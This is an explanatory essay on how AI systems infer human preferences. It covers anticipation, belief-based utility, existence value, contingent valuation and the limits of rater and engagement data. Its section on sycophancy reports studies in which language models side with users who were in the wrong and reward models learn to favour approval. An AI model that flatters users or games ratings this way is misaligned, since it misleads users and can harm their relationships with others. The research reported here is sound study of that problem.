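With so few students, the figure of 1.78 has a standard error of 0.49, so the best day for a kiss is uncertain. The payments were also hypothetical. But in *Thoughts and Players*, Molnar and Loewenstein describe a later experiment with real shocks, in which some participants dreaded the wait so much that they chose to receive a stronger shock immediately rather than wait for a weaker one.

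Loewenstein's explanation is that people start to enjoy or suffer an event before it happens. In a simplified version of the model that counts in days, the value today of an event *T* days away is

$$V(T) = d^{\,T} u + \sum_{k=1}^{T} d^{\,T-k} a_k$$

Here *u* is the pleasure of the event itself, $a_k$ is the pleasure of looking forward to it when it is *k* days away, and *d* is the share of its value that a pleasure keeps for each day of waiting.

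Mira will have dinner at a French restaurant, which will give her 10 points of pleasure. She is impatient, so her *d* is 0.9. The day before the dinner, she gets 3 points from thinking about it, and this amount halves with each day further from the dinner.

| Days until dinner | Value of the dinner | Value of looking forward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0 | 0 | 10.0 |
| 1 | 9.0 | 3.0 | 12.0 |
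| 2 | 8.1 | 4.2 | 12.3 |
| 3 | 7.3 | 4.5 | 11.8 |
| 7 | 4.8 | 3.5 | 8.3 |

Mira would most like to go in two days. A learner that did not account for anticipation could explain this only by inferring that a dinner gets 11 percent better with each day of delay. If it compared going tonight with going in a week, it would infer that she discounts the future by 2.6 percent a day, when the true rate is 10 percent. In both cases it would greatly overestimate her patience. If an assistant then booked her a surprise dinner in two days, she would have nothing to look forward to, and the dinner would be worth only 8.1 points to her today, less than if they had gone tonight.

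Loewenstein argues that ordinary estimates of people's discount rates have the same bias, which should be worst over short delays and for pleasures that are brief and easy to picture. A rate estimated from one kind of good may therefore not apply to another. For example, few people savour or dread their electricity bill, so a rate inferred from whether they pay extra for an energy-efficient air conditioner may not apply to goods they do savour or dread.

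The value of a dinner can also depend on what else is planned. Loewenstein asked 37 undergraduates whether they would rather have a fancy French dinner this weekend or next weekend, eating at home on the other weekends. Eighty-four percent chose next weekend. When he added a lobster dinner two weekends from now to both options, 57 percent chose to have the French dinner this weekend. So at least 41 percent of the students changed their preference because of a lobster dinner they would get either way. If the lobster dinner already gives them something to look forward to, they have less reason to delay the French one. A learner that adds up separate scores for each meal and date cannot fit both answers.

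Dread produces the opposite pattern. Loewenstein asked students for the smallest immediate payment they would accept to clean 100 hamster cages. On average, they wanted $30 to do it in the coming week and $37 to do it in a year. Only 2 of the 37 students asked for less to do it later. The model also explains why a man might avoid the dentist for years and then, after getting a card urging a visit, ask for the first available appointment. If he can't put the visit off for long enough, he would rather get it over with than spend weeks thinking about it.

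Some people postpone a pleasure so often that they never have it. Loewenstein mentions children who hoard their Halloween candy until it is stale and then throw it out. A learner with data on what they ate would infer that they don't like candy, though they may have enjoyed owning it for months. *Temporal Profiles of Instant Utility During Anticipation, Event, and Recall* (Baucells and Bellezza, 2016) adds the pleasure of remembering an event to the pleasures of anticipating and experiencing it. For a child who throws the candy away, almost all of the total pleasure comes from anticipation.

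### Beliefs that are pleasant to hold

Jeremy Bentham's eighteenth-century list of pleasures and pains included those of imagination, expectation and a good reputation. Molnar and Loewenstein describe how economists later dropped these and treated beliefs only as a means to better decisions. On that view, free information can never hurt anyone, because a person who finds it useless can ignore it. Since the 1970s and 1980s, a growing number of economists have again studied *belief-based utility*, the pleasure or pain of holding a belief, whether or not it is accurate.

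For example, Vera has a 20 percent chance of carrying a gene for an incurable disease. Her peace of mind would be worth 10 points if she knew she didn't have the gene and 0 if she knew she did. She mostly doesn't think about it now, and her peace of mind is worth 9. A free test would give her an 80 percent chance of 10 points and a 20 percent chance of 0, an average of 8, so she is better off not taking it. In the standard theory, probabilities only weight the outcomes, so her present situation would also have to be worth 8, and she would have no reason to refuse the test. A utility function can express Vera's motive only if the outcomes include what she believes.

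Identifying the motive is harder. Someone who skips the test because he hates needles would leave the same record as Vera. A doctor who already had a blood sample from each could tell them apart by offering the result, which only Vera would refuse, but often nobody makes such an offer. Molnar and Loewenstein describe a model by George Akerlof and William Dickens in which workers in a dangerous industry choose to believe that accidents are unlikely, which spares them fear but makes them less careful. A learner that knew the true risks and saw that these workers bought little safety equipment would infer that they didn't much mind being injured. That would be nearly the opposite of the truth, because they avoid thinking about accidents precisely because the thought frightens them so much.

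Lottery tickets raise the same problem. Joan pays 2 dollars for a ticket that returns 1 dollar on average, and she also insures her house. A taste for risk could explain the ticket, but it would not easily explain the insurance. Molnar and Loewenstein suggest that people like Joan are buying beliefs in both cases, a dream of winning and peace of mind. People also tend to give small probabilities too much weight, which alone could explain both purchases. But if Joan would rather have the ticket on Monday than five minutes before Saturday's draw, and sees little point in a second ticket, she is probably paying for a week of daydreaming. A system that mistook her enjoyment of the daydream for a taste for gambling might put her pension into speculative shares.

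In *The Transcending Power of Goods*, Beckert (2010) places such purchases in a general account of why people want things. A good has *physical value* for what it does, such as keeping its owner warm, and *positional value* for how it makes other people see her. It has *imaginative value* if it connects her, in her own mind, to an ideal, place or time that she can't otherwise reach. In Beckert's main example, a wine connoisseur told an interviewer to "imagine having Halley's Comet in your glass" as he recalled drinking a Chambertin from 1811, which was the height of Napoleon's success and, he said, the year the comet passed.

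The connoisseur mistook the comet of 1811 for Halley's, which didn't return until 1835. His pleasure evidently didn't depend on being right, though he might have enjoyed the wine less if somebody had corrected him as he drank it. A learner could predict what he would pay from the year on the label, but to predict how he would react to the correction, it would also need information about what he believed about that year.

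Positional and imaginative value are difficult to separate. If a buyer drinks a bottle of wine alone, that suggests he isn't trying to impress anyone, but Beckert argues that even private images draw on shared ideals. He borrows from the sociologist Émile Durkheim, who pointed out that soldiers risk their lives for a flag, although the cloth is cheap to replace. According to Beckert, the images fade unless people keep renewing them together, as owners of vintage cars do at club meetings. Prices paid while a group was enthusiastic may therefore later mislead a system that learns preferences from them, even if the goods haven't changed.

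People can't simply imagine whatever would please them most. The economist Thomas Schelling begins *The Mind as a Consuming Organ* (1988) with the night when Lassie, a dog on television, died. Millions of viewers cried, although most knew that the dog who played her was alive. Schelling asks whether they enjoyed the episode, and doubts that the producers could have consoled them by showing another version in which she lived. Viewers may wish that Lassie had lived and still not want a substitute ending. A system that wrote each viewer's favourite ending on request might get high ratings for every episode, but viewers who knew that Lassie would always survive would have less reason to worry about her.

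### Why people climb mountains

Much of what mountaineers choose to do is unpleasant at the time. In *Because It Is There*, Loewenstein (1999) drew on climbers' and explorers' own accounts, which describe much cold, hunger, exhaustion and fear and little enjoyment, even at the top. He argued that the usual idea of utility as something people get from consumption can't explain why they go. His alternatives included proving something to themselves or others, finishing what they had started, mastering a skill and finding meaning. Some of these are identity motives, which Akerlof and Kranton also saw in mountaineering. But a climber can also enjoy imagining a summit for years before going near it.

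More recent research supports the view that the summit is only part of the attraction. Kopp (2025), in *Why Do Consumers Risk Their Lives to Climb Mountains*, summarizes a study based on interviews and observation. Climbers in the study got most of their satisfaction from preparing, managing risk, belonging to a community and seeing themselves as climbers. The researchers started from a theory that awareness of death shapes people's behaviour and identity, so they may have been especially alert to such motives.

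Expedition records would show that a woman repeatedly pays thousands of dollars to climb mountains, where she is cold, tired and short of oxygen. If a learner's descriptions of her options included only temperature, effort, altitude and scenery, it might infer that she likes being cold, or that she puts up with the cold because she loves the view. If it inferred that she loves the view, it might offer her a helicopter to the summit. She would then have the view in comfort, but she couldn't honestly think of herself as having climbed the mountain.

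### Valuing places one will never visit

Joan's daydream and the climber's satisfaction are both in their minds. Caldwell (2019), in *Cognitive goods, normal goods and the market for information*, points out that people also care about news that can't measurably affect their own lives. They may just enjoy following it. But some of them want the events to turn out well, and would want this even if they never heard the result.

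The economist John Krutilla brought goods of this kind into the economics of nature with a 1967 article, "Conservation Reconsidered". He argued that some people are glad to know that wilderness still exists, although they would hate to be in it. Economists now call this *existence value*. Krutilla worried that market prices would not reflect it, because the owner of a canyon can charge visitors but not people who are just glad it exists. Destroying wilderness could also be a permanent mistake, because nobody can make another Grand Canyon if people later want more wilderness.

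Existence value poses no problem for a utility function. Ingrid, a bus driver, wants a remote valley to stay wild, and we can write her utility as

$$U = u(c) + v(q)$$

where *c* is everything she chooses for herself and *q* is the condition of the valley. But nothing she does on an ordinary day affects *q*. Whether she is choosing a lunch or a flat, $v(q)$ is the same for each option and cancels, like Norma's *W*. Her choices would be the same if the valley were worth nothing to her or if she would give up a month's pay to save it.

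Economists can often infer what a park is worth to its visitors from how far they travel to see it, but Ingrid will never make the trip. She might donate to a conservation group, but her 20 dollars would protect very little of the valley, so she could care a lot and still decide that giving was pointless. She could also give mainly for the warm glow, like Bea at the collection box, in which case her gift would make her seem to care about the valley more than she does. Referendums on a tax to protect a valley are rare, but her vote in one would be better evidence, because it would concern the whole valley and everyone's money.

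### Asking what people would pay

Economists have tried to fill this gap by describing such a referendum in a survey and asking people how they would vote, a method called *contingent valuation*. The method became bitterly disputed after the tanker *Exxon Valdez* spilled about 11 million gallons of oil off Alaska in 1989. Richard Carson and colleagues, working for the state, asked 1,043 people across the United States about a programme of escort ships that would prevent a similar spill over the next ten years. Each person said whether they would vote for the programme if it cost their household a one-time tax of a given amount. The researchers estimated from the answers that the median household would pay about 31 dollars, which gives a national total of 2.8 billion dollars.

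Research that Exxon funded cast doubt on such figures. William Desvousges and colleagues asked separate groups of people what they would pay to cover ponds of waste oil in which migrating birds were drowning. This is what they offered on average:

| Birds saved each year | Average offer | Offer per bird |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | $80 | 4 cents |
| 20,000 | $78 | 0.39 cents |
| 200,000 | $88 | 0.044 cents |

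If these offers measured how much people valued the birds, saving a hundred times as many would be worth only a tenth more. Daniel Kahneman and Jack Knetsch proposed in 1992 that people who answer such questions are buying moral satisfaction, and that a small good cause can provide nearly as much of it as a large one. Kahneman and other colleagues later suggested that people respond to a mental image of one exhausted bird soaked in oil, which is the same for 2,000 birds as for 200,000. On this account, a learner that treated the offers as the value of the birds would be assigning them a value that came from the image.

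Peter Diamond and Jerry Hausman concluded in 1994 that contingent valuation surveys don't measure preferences for the environment, and that courts and governments would do better without them. Michael Hanemann defended the method in the same issue of the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*. He objected that the bird researchers had stopped people in shopping malls and told them that the birds were "much less than 1%", "less than 1%" or "about 2%" of the population. Someone who thought in percentages would have seen little difference between the three versions. Carson reported in a 1997 review that most studies that tested whether people would pay more for a larger benefit had found that they would. In 1993, a panel convened by the US government and chaired by the Nobel laureates Kenneth Arrow and Robert Solow had said that careful surveys could provide a starting point for courts assessing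 damages, but it wanted researchers to check that the answers responded to the size of the benefit.

Hanemann's objections make the bird study weak evidence that people don't care about numbers. But even when people offer more money for more of a good, the amounts may still be wrong. Critics proposed a stricter test, in which one group values two lakes together, another values the first lake, and a third values the second lake after hearing that the first is already safe and paid for. Apart from the effect of having slightly less money, the separate values should add up to the combined one. If people would pay 30 dollars for both lakes, 25 for the first and 20 for the second, the extra 15 dollars can't be part of what the lakes are worth to them. Desvousges and other colleagues ran a test of this kind in 2015, and the separate values added up to far more than the combined one. Defenders of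 the original survey disputed how the team had run the test.

Defenders also argue that people can have reason to take these surveys seriously. Carson and Theodore Groves argued in 2007 that people have reason to answer a yes-or-no question as they would vote if they believe that the survey may influence a decision and that they would have to pay for the result. This makes the answers more like choices, but respondents still have only a few minutes to form a view about something most of them have never had to price.

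There is therefore much stronger evidence that many people value places they will never visit than there is for any particular estimate of that value. But leaving out the surveys doesn't make a learner neutral. If it only has data on what Ingrid buys and where she goes, and it plans as though nothing else matters to her, it assigns the valley a value of zero.

### The experience machine

Ingrid might also be mistaken about what she wants. Perhaps she only wants to feel that the valley is safe. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick used a thought experiment to separate wanting something from wanting the experience of having it. He imagined a machine that can give you any experiences you like, such as writing a great novel or making a friend, while you float in a tank with electrodes attached to your brain. You choose the experiences in advance, and once inside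 you believe they are real. Nozick thought most of us would refuse to plug in, because we want to do certain things and be certain kinds of people, not just have the experience of it.

If he was right, a climber who enjoys thinking about the summit wants to climb the mountain, and her pleasure comes from believing that she will. The machine could give her that belief without the climb. It could also convince Ingrid that her valley was untouched while a mining company dug it up.

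Bernheim and colleagues relied on the premise that people ultimately want only certain states of mind when they measured guilt and pride. That premise implies that people should plug into Nozick's experience machine if it really offers better experiences. Most people say they wouldn't. In a survey Dan Weijers published in 2014, 84 percent of students turned the machine down. But many of them gave reasons that Nozick had tried to exclude, such as worries that the machine would break down or that their families needed them.

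They may also have been attached to the life they already had. Felipe De Brigard tested this in 2010 by reversing the starting point. He asked students to imagine learning that they had been living in such a machine all their lives by mistake, and could stay or leave. He told some students nothing about their real life, and told others that they were really a millionaire artist in Monaco or a prisoner in a maximum-security prison.

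| Present life | Real life | Chose the machine |
|---|---|---|
| Real (Weijers) | The one they have now | 16% |
| In the machine (De Brigard) | Unknown | 46% |
| In the machine (De Brigard) | Millionaire artist | 50% |
| In the machine (De Brigard) | Prisoner | 87% |

Under the noisy-choice formula, reality would score 1.7 points higher than the machine for Weijers's students, but only 0.2 points higher for the participants De Brigard told nothing about their real lives. A learner with only one of these sets of answers would misjudge how much people care about reality in general. Weijers also tried to remove the effect of the starting point by asking people to choose for a stranger who had already spent half his life in a machine, and they split almost evenly.

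These results weaken Nozick's argument, since many of the refusals seem to reflect a preference for the familiar, but they don't show that people care only about experiences. Those who stayed may have wanted to keep the people and projects they knew, and thought of these as real enough. About half of De Brigard's students said they would leave the only life they could remember for one they knew nothing about. Curiosity may explain some of these answers, but a person who cared only about how her life felt would have little reason to take the risk. All the answers are also hypothetical, and people asked to imagine a perfect illusion may still distrust it.

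An assistant that chooses Ingrid's news might learn that she finishes cheerful articles about the valley and closes the app after gloomy ones. If it then showed her only cheerful articles, she would read more and probably rate the service more highly. This might be kind if she wanted only to feel that the valley was safe. But if she wanted the valley itself to survive, she would lose the chance to oppose a mine there, because she would never read about the public hearing.

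## What the preference data used to train AI systems record

An assistant could learn more about Ingrid by asking whether she wants to hear about threats to the valley. Researchers have had some success with such questions, for example by asking students whether they would prefer a world without TikTok. But developers train AI systems mostly on clicks, viewing times and choices between two answers, which leave out much that people could have told them.

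### What a rater sees

Suppose Nadia forgets Tom's birthday a week after he gave up his Saturday to carry her boxes. She asks a chatbot whether to apologize or let it go. The chatbot's developer shows Priya, a contractor, the question and two possible answers. Answer A tells Nadia that she has had a lot on her mind and that a real friend will understand. Answer B tells her to call Tom today. Priya picks B and goes on to the next question.

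Priya doesn't know whether Tom cares about birthdays, whether Nadia also forgot the last one, or whether Nadia might show him the chatbot's answer. She will never find out how he reacted. The reward model gets even less information, only the question, the two answers and the fact that B won. The record doesn't include Priya's reason for picking B, which may have been that a friend once forgot Priya's birthday, that her instructions favour definite advice, or that B was shorter.

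The form of the question also affects what Priya can express. Lambert describes the eight-point scale that raters used for early versions of the chatbot Claude. It ran from a strong preference for one answer to a strong preference for the other and had no midpoint, so a rater who thought the answers equally good still had to favour one. Other interfaces allow ties, and many products offer only a thumbs up or down. None of these formats lets her say that her preference depends on Tom. Developers also usually reduce the judgments to a winner and a loser before training, which discards whether she thought B was slightly or far better.

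Raters often work quickly and in small groups. The contractors who compared robot videos for Christiano and colleagues took three to five seconds per pair, though written answers take longer to read. Long Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), they acknowledged that their method aligned the model with the preferences of "a specific group of people (mostly our labelers and researchers)".

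Pairs of these contractors agreed about which answer was better roughly 73 percent of the time. This would happen if they all had the same ranking but picked the worse answer by mistake 16 percent of the time. It would also happen if nobody made mistakes but 54 percent of the questions divided the contractors evenly. The noisy-choice model assumes the first explanation, so if the second is right, the model treats real differences in what people value as error. Lambert lists this among the open questions about preference data, along with whether raters follow their instructions or their own values.

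Those instructions can change a rater's picks even if the rater's opinions stay the same. Ouyang and colleagues told contractors to put helpfulness to the user first when producing training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. Priya might therefore pick A under one set of instructions and B under the other. If she thinks her employer will compare her picks with other people's, she also has a reason to pick what she expects the others to pick.

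Outsiders can rarely check how much these factors matter. According to Lambert, companies almost never publish their instructions to raters. OpenAI released the InstructGPT instructions but later deleted them, and he had to recover a copy. A contract for human data may also forbid the buyer to publish the data. A typical contract costs about $500,000, and the buyer discards much of the first batches while working out what to ask for.

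### What holds attention and what people want

Social media companies can avoid some of these problems by learning from the users themselves. In 2023, Twitter ranked tweets by predicting ten kinds of engagement, including whether a user would reply, retweet or linger for at least two minutes. But a user who lingers because a tweet infuriates her leaves the same record as one who lingers because she enjoys it.

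Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, tested whether this ranking gave users what they said they wanted. In February 2023, 806 American users installed a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets the ranking would have shown them. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts each user followed. They mixed the two sets and asked each user about every tweet, including whether they wanted to see others like it.

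Overall, users liked the engagement-ranked tweets slightly more than the chronological ones (by 0.06 standard deviations), but they liked the political tweets in the engagement-ranked feed less than those in the chronological feed (by 0.18 standard deviations). The engagement-ranked political tweets expressed far more anger (by 0.75 standard deviations), and the ranking left users feeling worse about their political opponents. Twitter's own experiments had found that engagement ranking kept people on the site longer, so a ranking can increase time on the site while showing users political tweets they want less.

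The researchers then built a third feed for each user from the ten tweets she most wanted to see. It was less angry and less partisan than Twitter's ranking. But almost all of the drop in partisanship and hostility came from removing attacks on the user's own side and tweets by her opponents. Attacks on her opponents were about as common as in Twitter's ranking.

This suggests that people's stated preferences reflect a good deal of group identity. It also makes it less likely that users were just giving the researchers respectable answers. If users had mainly wanted to seem fair-minded, they would probably have rejected attacks on their opponents too.

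Many tweets tied for a place in the third feed because users could answer only "yes", "no" or "indifferent". When the researchers added a value of their own to these answers, by breaking ties in favour of tweets without hostility, the feed contained much less hostility towards opponents and no longer favoured the user's own side more than the other feeds did.

Milli and colleagues had only about 20 tweets per user to choose from, and Twitter's ranking had already selected half of them. If those tweets had included more civil ones from opponents, some might have appeared in the resulting feed. The participants were younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in general. Real platforms seldom have survey answers for each post, so they continue to rank mostly by engagement.

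### Why more use need not mean more benefit

How much people use a product may not be even a rough guide to whether a change to it benefits them. Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan show why in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (2022). In their model, a user has an impulsive side and a reflective side, which value posts differently. If a post appeals to the impulsive side, she keeps reading whatever the reflective side thinks. Otherwise, the reflective side decides whether she stays.

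In a simplified version, the first 5 posts in Lena's feed are each worth 3 points to her reflective side, and the rest are worth nothing. Reading any post takes time that she could have spent on something worth 1 point. After the good posts run out, she would like to stop, but at each new post impulse keeps her reading with probability *p*. On average, she reads $p/(1-p)$ worthless posts before she stops.

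The company can redesign the feed in two ways:

| | Good posts | Chance that impulse keeps her reading | Posts read on average | Net benefit to Lena |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original feed | 5 | 50% | 6 | 9 points |
| More tempting feed | 5 | 80% | 9 | 6 points |
| Better feed | 8 | 50% | 9 | 15 points |

Both redesigns increase Lena's reading by half, but one makes her worse off. A company that looked just at how many posts she reads could not tell which redesign had helped her, even if it cared only about her welfare. If *p* rose above about 91 percent, the wasted time would outweigh all 5 good posts, and her reflective side would be better off if she never opened the app. The company might then see her use rise with each redesign until she deleted her account.

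Lena would read too much even if nobody else used the app, so her problem differs from that of the students who stayed on TikTok because their friends were there. The Twitter results fit the model but don't establish it. Milli and colleagues measured whether people wanted to see more tweets like the ones in each feed, which isn't quite the same as whether reading them was worth the time.

### Ratings of flattery

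Twitter users disliked some of the content that engagement ranking favoured, so asking them what they wanted helped. Asking helps less when people like something that may be bad for them. The best-studied example is *sycophancy*, the tendency of AI systems to flatter users or agree with them too readily.

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, tested 11 language models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. The forum's users had judged every poster to be in the wrong. On average, the models sided with the poster in 51 percent of cases.

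The researchers then had 800 people discuss a real conflict from their past with one of two versions of the language model GPT-4o for eight turns. One version was instructed to treat the user's actions as reasonable, the other to treat them as unreasonable. People who talked to the approving version rated themselves 25 percent higher on being in the right than those who talked to the other version. They were also 10 percent less willing to repair the relationship, measured by asking whether they should apologize, do something to make things better or change something about themselves. Yet they rated the answers they got 9 percent higher in quality and were 13 percent more willing to use that version again.

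The effects were larger when people read about a conflict adapted from one of the forum's posts and imagined being the person at fault. In that experiment, approval reduced willingness to repair the relationship by 28 percent. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) added a similar experiment with 801 people when they published the work in *Science*, and found a 21 percent reduction. Participants trusted the reply less when they thought an AI had written it, but it influenced their judgment about as much as when they thought a person had.

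If developers train a reward model on ratings like these, it will learn to score approval highly without learning why people liked it. Participants often called the approving AI "objective" or "fair", so some may have wanted honest advice and believed they were getting it. Others may have enjoyed being told they were good people, or felt that somebody finally understood them. A user who wanted honest advice would presumably like to know that the developer had instructed the AI to agree with her, while someone who wanted comfort after a bad day might prefer not to know.

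The experiments probably overstate how much harm approval does, because they compared it with disapproval. Participants in the live chats discussed ambiguous conflicts from their own lives, and nobody established who was at fault. The disapproving AI may have persuaded some of them that they owed an apology when they didn't. Cheng and colleagues did not include a neutral version because they found that people often took neutral answers as approval.

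In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) did use a neutral AI, which presented several points of view without agreeing or disagreeing. In an experiment with 1,099 people, a single conversation with a sycophantic AI did not make them blame the other person more, or make them less likely to consider that person's perspective, than a conversation with the neutral AI did. Willingness to apologize is a different outcome, but this result suggests that disapproval caused part of the gap that Cheng and colleagues found.

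Some effects appeared even when the sycophantic AI was compared with the neutral one. In a three-week study of 1,364 people, those who had regular conversations with the sycophantic AI were less satisfied with their real-world social interactions, rating them 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 in the neutral group. They spent as much time with other people, but they felt almost as well understood by the AI as by the people in their lives. In the researchers' analysis, feeling understood by the AI accounted for about two fifths of the drop in satisfaction. A thumbs up at the end of a pleasant conversation does not record these effects.

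The same researchers let 500 people try a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging AI without telling them which was which. Asked which they would most like to keep talking to, 54.6 percent chose the sycophantic AI. If the remaining choices had been split equally between the other two, the noisy-choice formula would give the sycophantic AI a score about 0.9 higher than either of them. People who chose it were more likely to say it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, while people who chose the challenging AI were more likely to say it gave the most objective advice. A developer who kept only the choices, without these reasons, would conclude that the sycophantic AI was better overall.

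Warning people about flattery before asking for their ratings might do little to reduce its influence. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), 2,610 people talked to a sycophantic AI about a conflict. Some saw a banner throughout the conversation saying that the AI might validate them even when they were wrong. The banner slightly reduced their trust in the AI and their willingness to use it again, but it had no reliable effect on how right they thought they were or on their willingness to repair the relationship.

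People who saw the banner also felt just as understood. Warned raters might therefore score flattery somewhat lower, but they would still feel understood, which is what many people liked most about it. Everyone in this experiment talked to the sycophantic AI, so it doesn't retest whether flattery reduces willingness to apologize. Overlapping teams ran all these studies, and independent researchers still need to test the effect on apologies against a neutral AI.

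An answer can affect people who don't rate it. If Nadia had received answer A, she might have given it a thumbs up and done nothing about the birthday. Tom would have gone without an apology, but he couldn't have rated the answer because he would never have seen it.

### What language models learn from text

Before raters compare a language model's answers, the model has already learned from an enormous amount of text, including novels, advice columns and forum arguments. These describe guilt and friendship in far more detail than a pick between two answers does. Defenders of preference learning can therefore reply that a pick doesn't need to contain Priya's motive, as long as it indicates which of the motives the model already represents is relevant.

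Some evidence supports this. Milli and colleagues had GPT-4 judge how angry, partisan or hostile each tweet was, and its judgments led to broadly the same results as the users' own. In the experiments on conflicts, the approving and disapproving versions of GPT-4o were the same model with different instructions. The model could already argue that the user should apologize, so it didn't need thousands of ratings to learn what an apology is for.

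But the picks can also indicate the wrong motive. Suppose a learner considers two explanations of what raters want, honest advice and approval. On most questions both explanations favour the same answer, so those picks don't support one over the other. On 10 questions they favour different answers. If raters want honest advice, they pick the honest answer 75 percent of the time, and if they want approval, they pick it 25 percent of the time. Each pick of the honest answer therefore triples the odds that raters want honest advice rather than approval, and each pick of the other answer divides those odds by three.

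Suppose the learner has learned from text to treat honesty as three times as likely as approval. If raters then pick the approving answer on 6 of the 10 questions, it will treat approval as three times as likely as honesty. If they pick it on 5, the odds don't change. Real training doesn't calculate these odds explicitly, but a model that has learned what honesty is can still learn to flatter from ratings that favour flattery.

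Text is also better evidence about people in general than about a particular person. A model trained on text about many devoted sisters may predict that the coffee drinker goes to her brother's café out of affection, even if she goes out of guilt. What people write about their motives may also be misleading, because they usually write for others to read. Rosa gave 10 dollars because she couldn't bear to refuse a fundraiser in person, but she would probably rather write that she wanted to help sick children.

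### How well models predict people

In *Large Language Models Assume People are More Rational than We Really are* (2024), Ryan Liu and colleagues compared predictions by GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus and other models with a large set of human choices between gambles. The predictions were closer to expected value theory, in which people take whatever pays most on average, than to people's actual choices. For example, many people would take 45 dollars for certain over an even chance of 100 dollars, but a model that relied on expected value would predict that they choose the gamble, because it pays 50 on average. It would also predict that people buy neither lottery tickets nor home insurance.

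Liu and colleagues also had the models infer what people wanted from what they had chosen. These inferences correlated strongly with those of human observers, because people, like the models, tend to assume that others choose rationally. This agreement makes the models' errors harder to correct. If a model misreads Joan the way most observers would, a rater who makes the same mistake will probably approve of its explanation.

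These were choices about money, with no friends or audience involved, and newer models have since replaced the ones Liu and colleagues tested. Later work shows that training can improve the predictions. *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (2025) describes Centaur, an existing language model that Marcel Binz and colleagues trained further on more than 10 million choices made by over 60,000 people in 160 psychology experiments. Centaur predicted new participants' choices better than the original model did, and better than most of the specialized theories that psychologists had developed for particular tasks.

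Centaur supports the reply only in part. If the original model had already learned from text how people choose, training it on extra choices should have added little. The training data also described what each participant had seen and been told, information that ordinary preference data often lack. Most of the experiments concerned topics such as learning, memory and gambling, so Centaur's success doesn't show that a model can tell affection from guilt.

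Results from games raise doubts about using models as substitutes for people. In *Take caution in using LLMs as human surrogates* (2025), Yuan Gao and colleagues had models play a game that rewards players for staying exactly one step ahead of their opponents. Nearly all the methods they tried failed to reproduce the spread of human choices. *Rationality Check! Benchmarking the Rationality of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that groups of models cooperated more than people do and differed less from one another.

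These tests measure how models act, and a cooperative model might still correctly predict that a person will be selfish. But the lack of variety matters if developers use models in place of human raters. Andreoni and Miller's subjects included selfish people, people who equalized payoffs and people who wanted the largest total. If simulated raters all resembled the most cooperative of these subjects, their data would be consistent but wouldn't represent the range of motives among real people.

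### What researchers mean by human values

A developer who wants a chatbot to sound pleasant can reasonably train it on data about which answers people find pleasant. The gaps in the data matter more if the developer claims to be aligning the chatbot with human values. Research papers that make this claim often don't explain what it means.

Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, read 94 papers on value alignment and answered a list of questions about each. They found that 79 percent neither defined nor described values. Eighty-two percent used preferences in place of values, and 9 percent based values on principles. Ninety-one percent did not identify a group of people whose values the system should follow. Only 29 papers gave the number of raters, usually fewer than 100, and some used language models as raters instead of people.

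The researchers' selection method probably raised the figure for preferences. They started with four influential papers, including those by Christiano and colleagues and by Ouyang and colleagues, and collected 576 later papers that cited at least one of them. Three of the four report training systems on human comparisons, and the fourth also studies models that learn from preferences, so papers that cite them are likely to use similar methods. The researchers then favoured highly cited papers and kept those they agreed were centrally about value alignment. The 82 percent therefore describes a prominent line of research, and the share could be much lower in work that starts from law, philosophy or social choice.

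The answers also depended on who was reading. Smart and colleagues had two team members read each paper and reported overall agreement of around 85 percent, but the agreement rates they list for 15 questions average only 70 percent. The readers agreed 85.5 percent of the time on whether a paper treated values as preferences or principles, so that finding is fairly secure for these papers. They agreed 75 percent of the time on whether a paper defined values at all. After correction for chance, their agreement on that question was 0.22 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, so the figure of 79 percent is less certain than it looks.

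Readers agreed even less often on how richly the papers described values. Smart and colleagues called a description *thin* if it treated values only as something to calculate with, and *thick* if it placed them in a social setting. A score of 1.1 for answer B would be thin, while a thick description might explain what people owe a friend who has just given up his Saturday for them. They classified 66 percent of the papers as thin, 3 percent as thick and the rest as unclear. But two readers of the same paper agreed only 52.8 percent of the time, even though their team had written the definitions. The review is therefore better evidence that these papers rely on preferences than that almost none of them describes values in a social setting.

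## Learning reasons and values as well as choices

Priya could have told the developer why Nadia should call Tom, for example that people owe a friend an apology even when it is late. That reason would have applied to much more than birthdays. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want AI systems to learn from reasons like this. They call the usual approach *preferentist* because it treats preferences as an adequate representation of what people value and then tries to satisfy them. Edelman and colleagues want to replace it with *thick models of value*, which give values and norms a definite structure and record how people justify them. They concede that these models are "still mostly theoretical" and have few implementations, so the case against relying on preferences alone is more developed than the alternatives.

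### The argument from reasons

Both papers argue roughly as follows. People act for reasons, and they state many of them in *thick concepts* such as "loyal", "tactful" or "healthy", which both describe and evaluate something. A ranking of options leaves the reasons out. Reasons that favour the same option today may favour different options tomorrow, so a learner that has only rankings will misjudge some new cases.

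Suppose Nadia picks a quiet restaurant over a loud one on 90 percent of her Thursdays with Tom. Noise may give her headaches, or she may think Tom likes to talk. A learner that has thought of both explanations could give a place $w_q$ points for being quiet and $w_t$ points for suiting Tom. On Thursdays the quiet restaurant has both advantages, so her choices determine only the total:

$$w_q + w_t = 2.2$$

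Then Tom decides to spend his birthday in a karaoke bar. The bar suits Tom and the restaurant is quiet, so the bar's lead over the restaurant is $w_t - w_q$.

| How the 2.2 points divide | Predicted chance that Nadia picks the karaoke bar |
|---|---|
| All for quiet | 10% |
| Half for each | 50% |
| All for suiting Tom | 90% |

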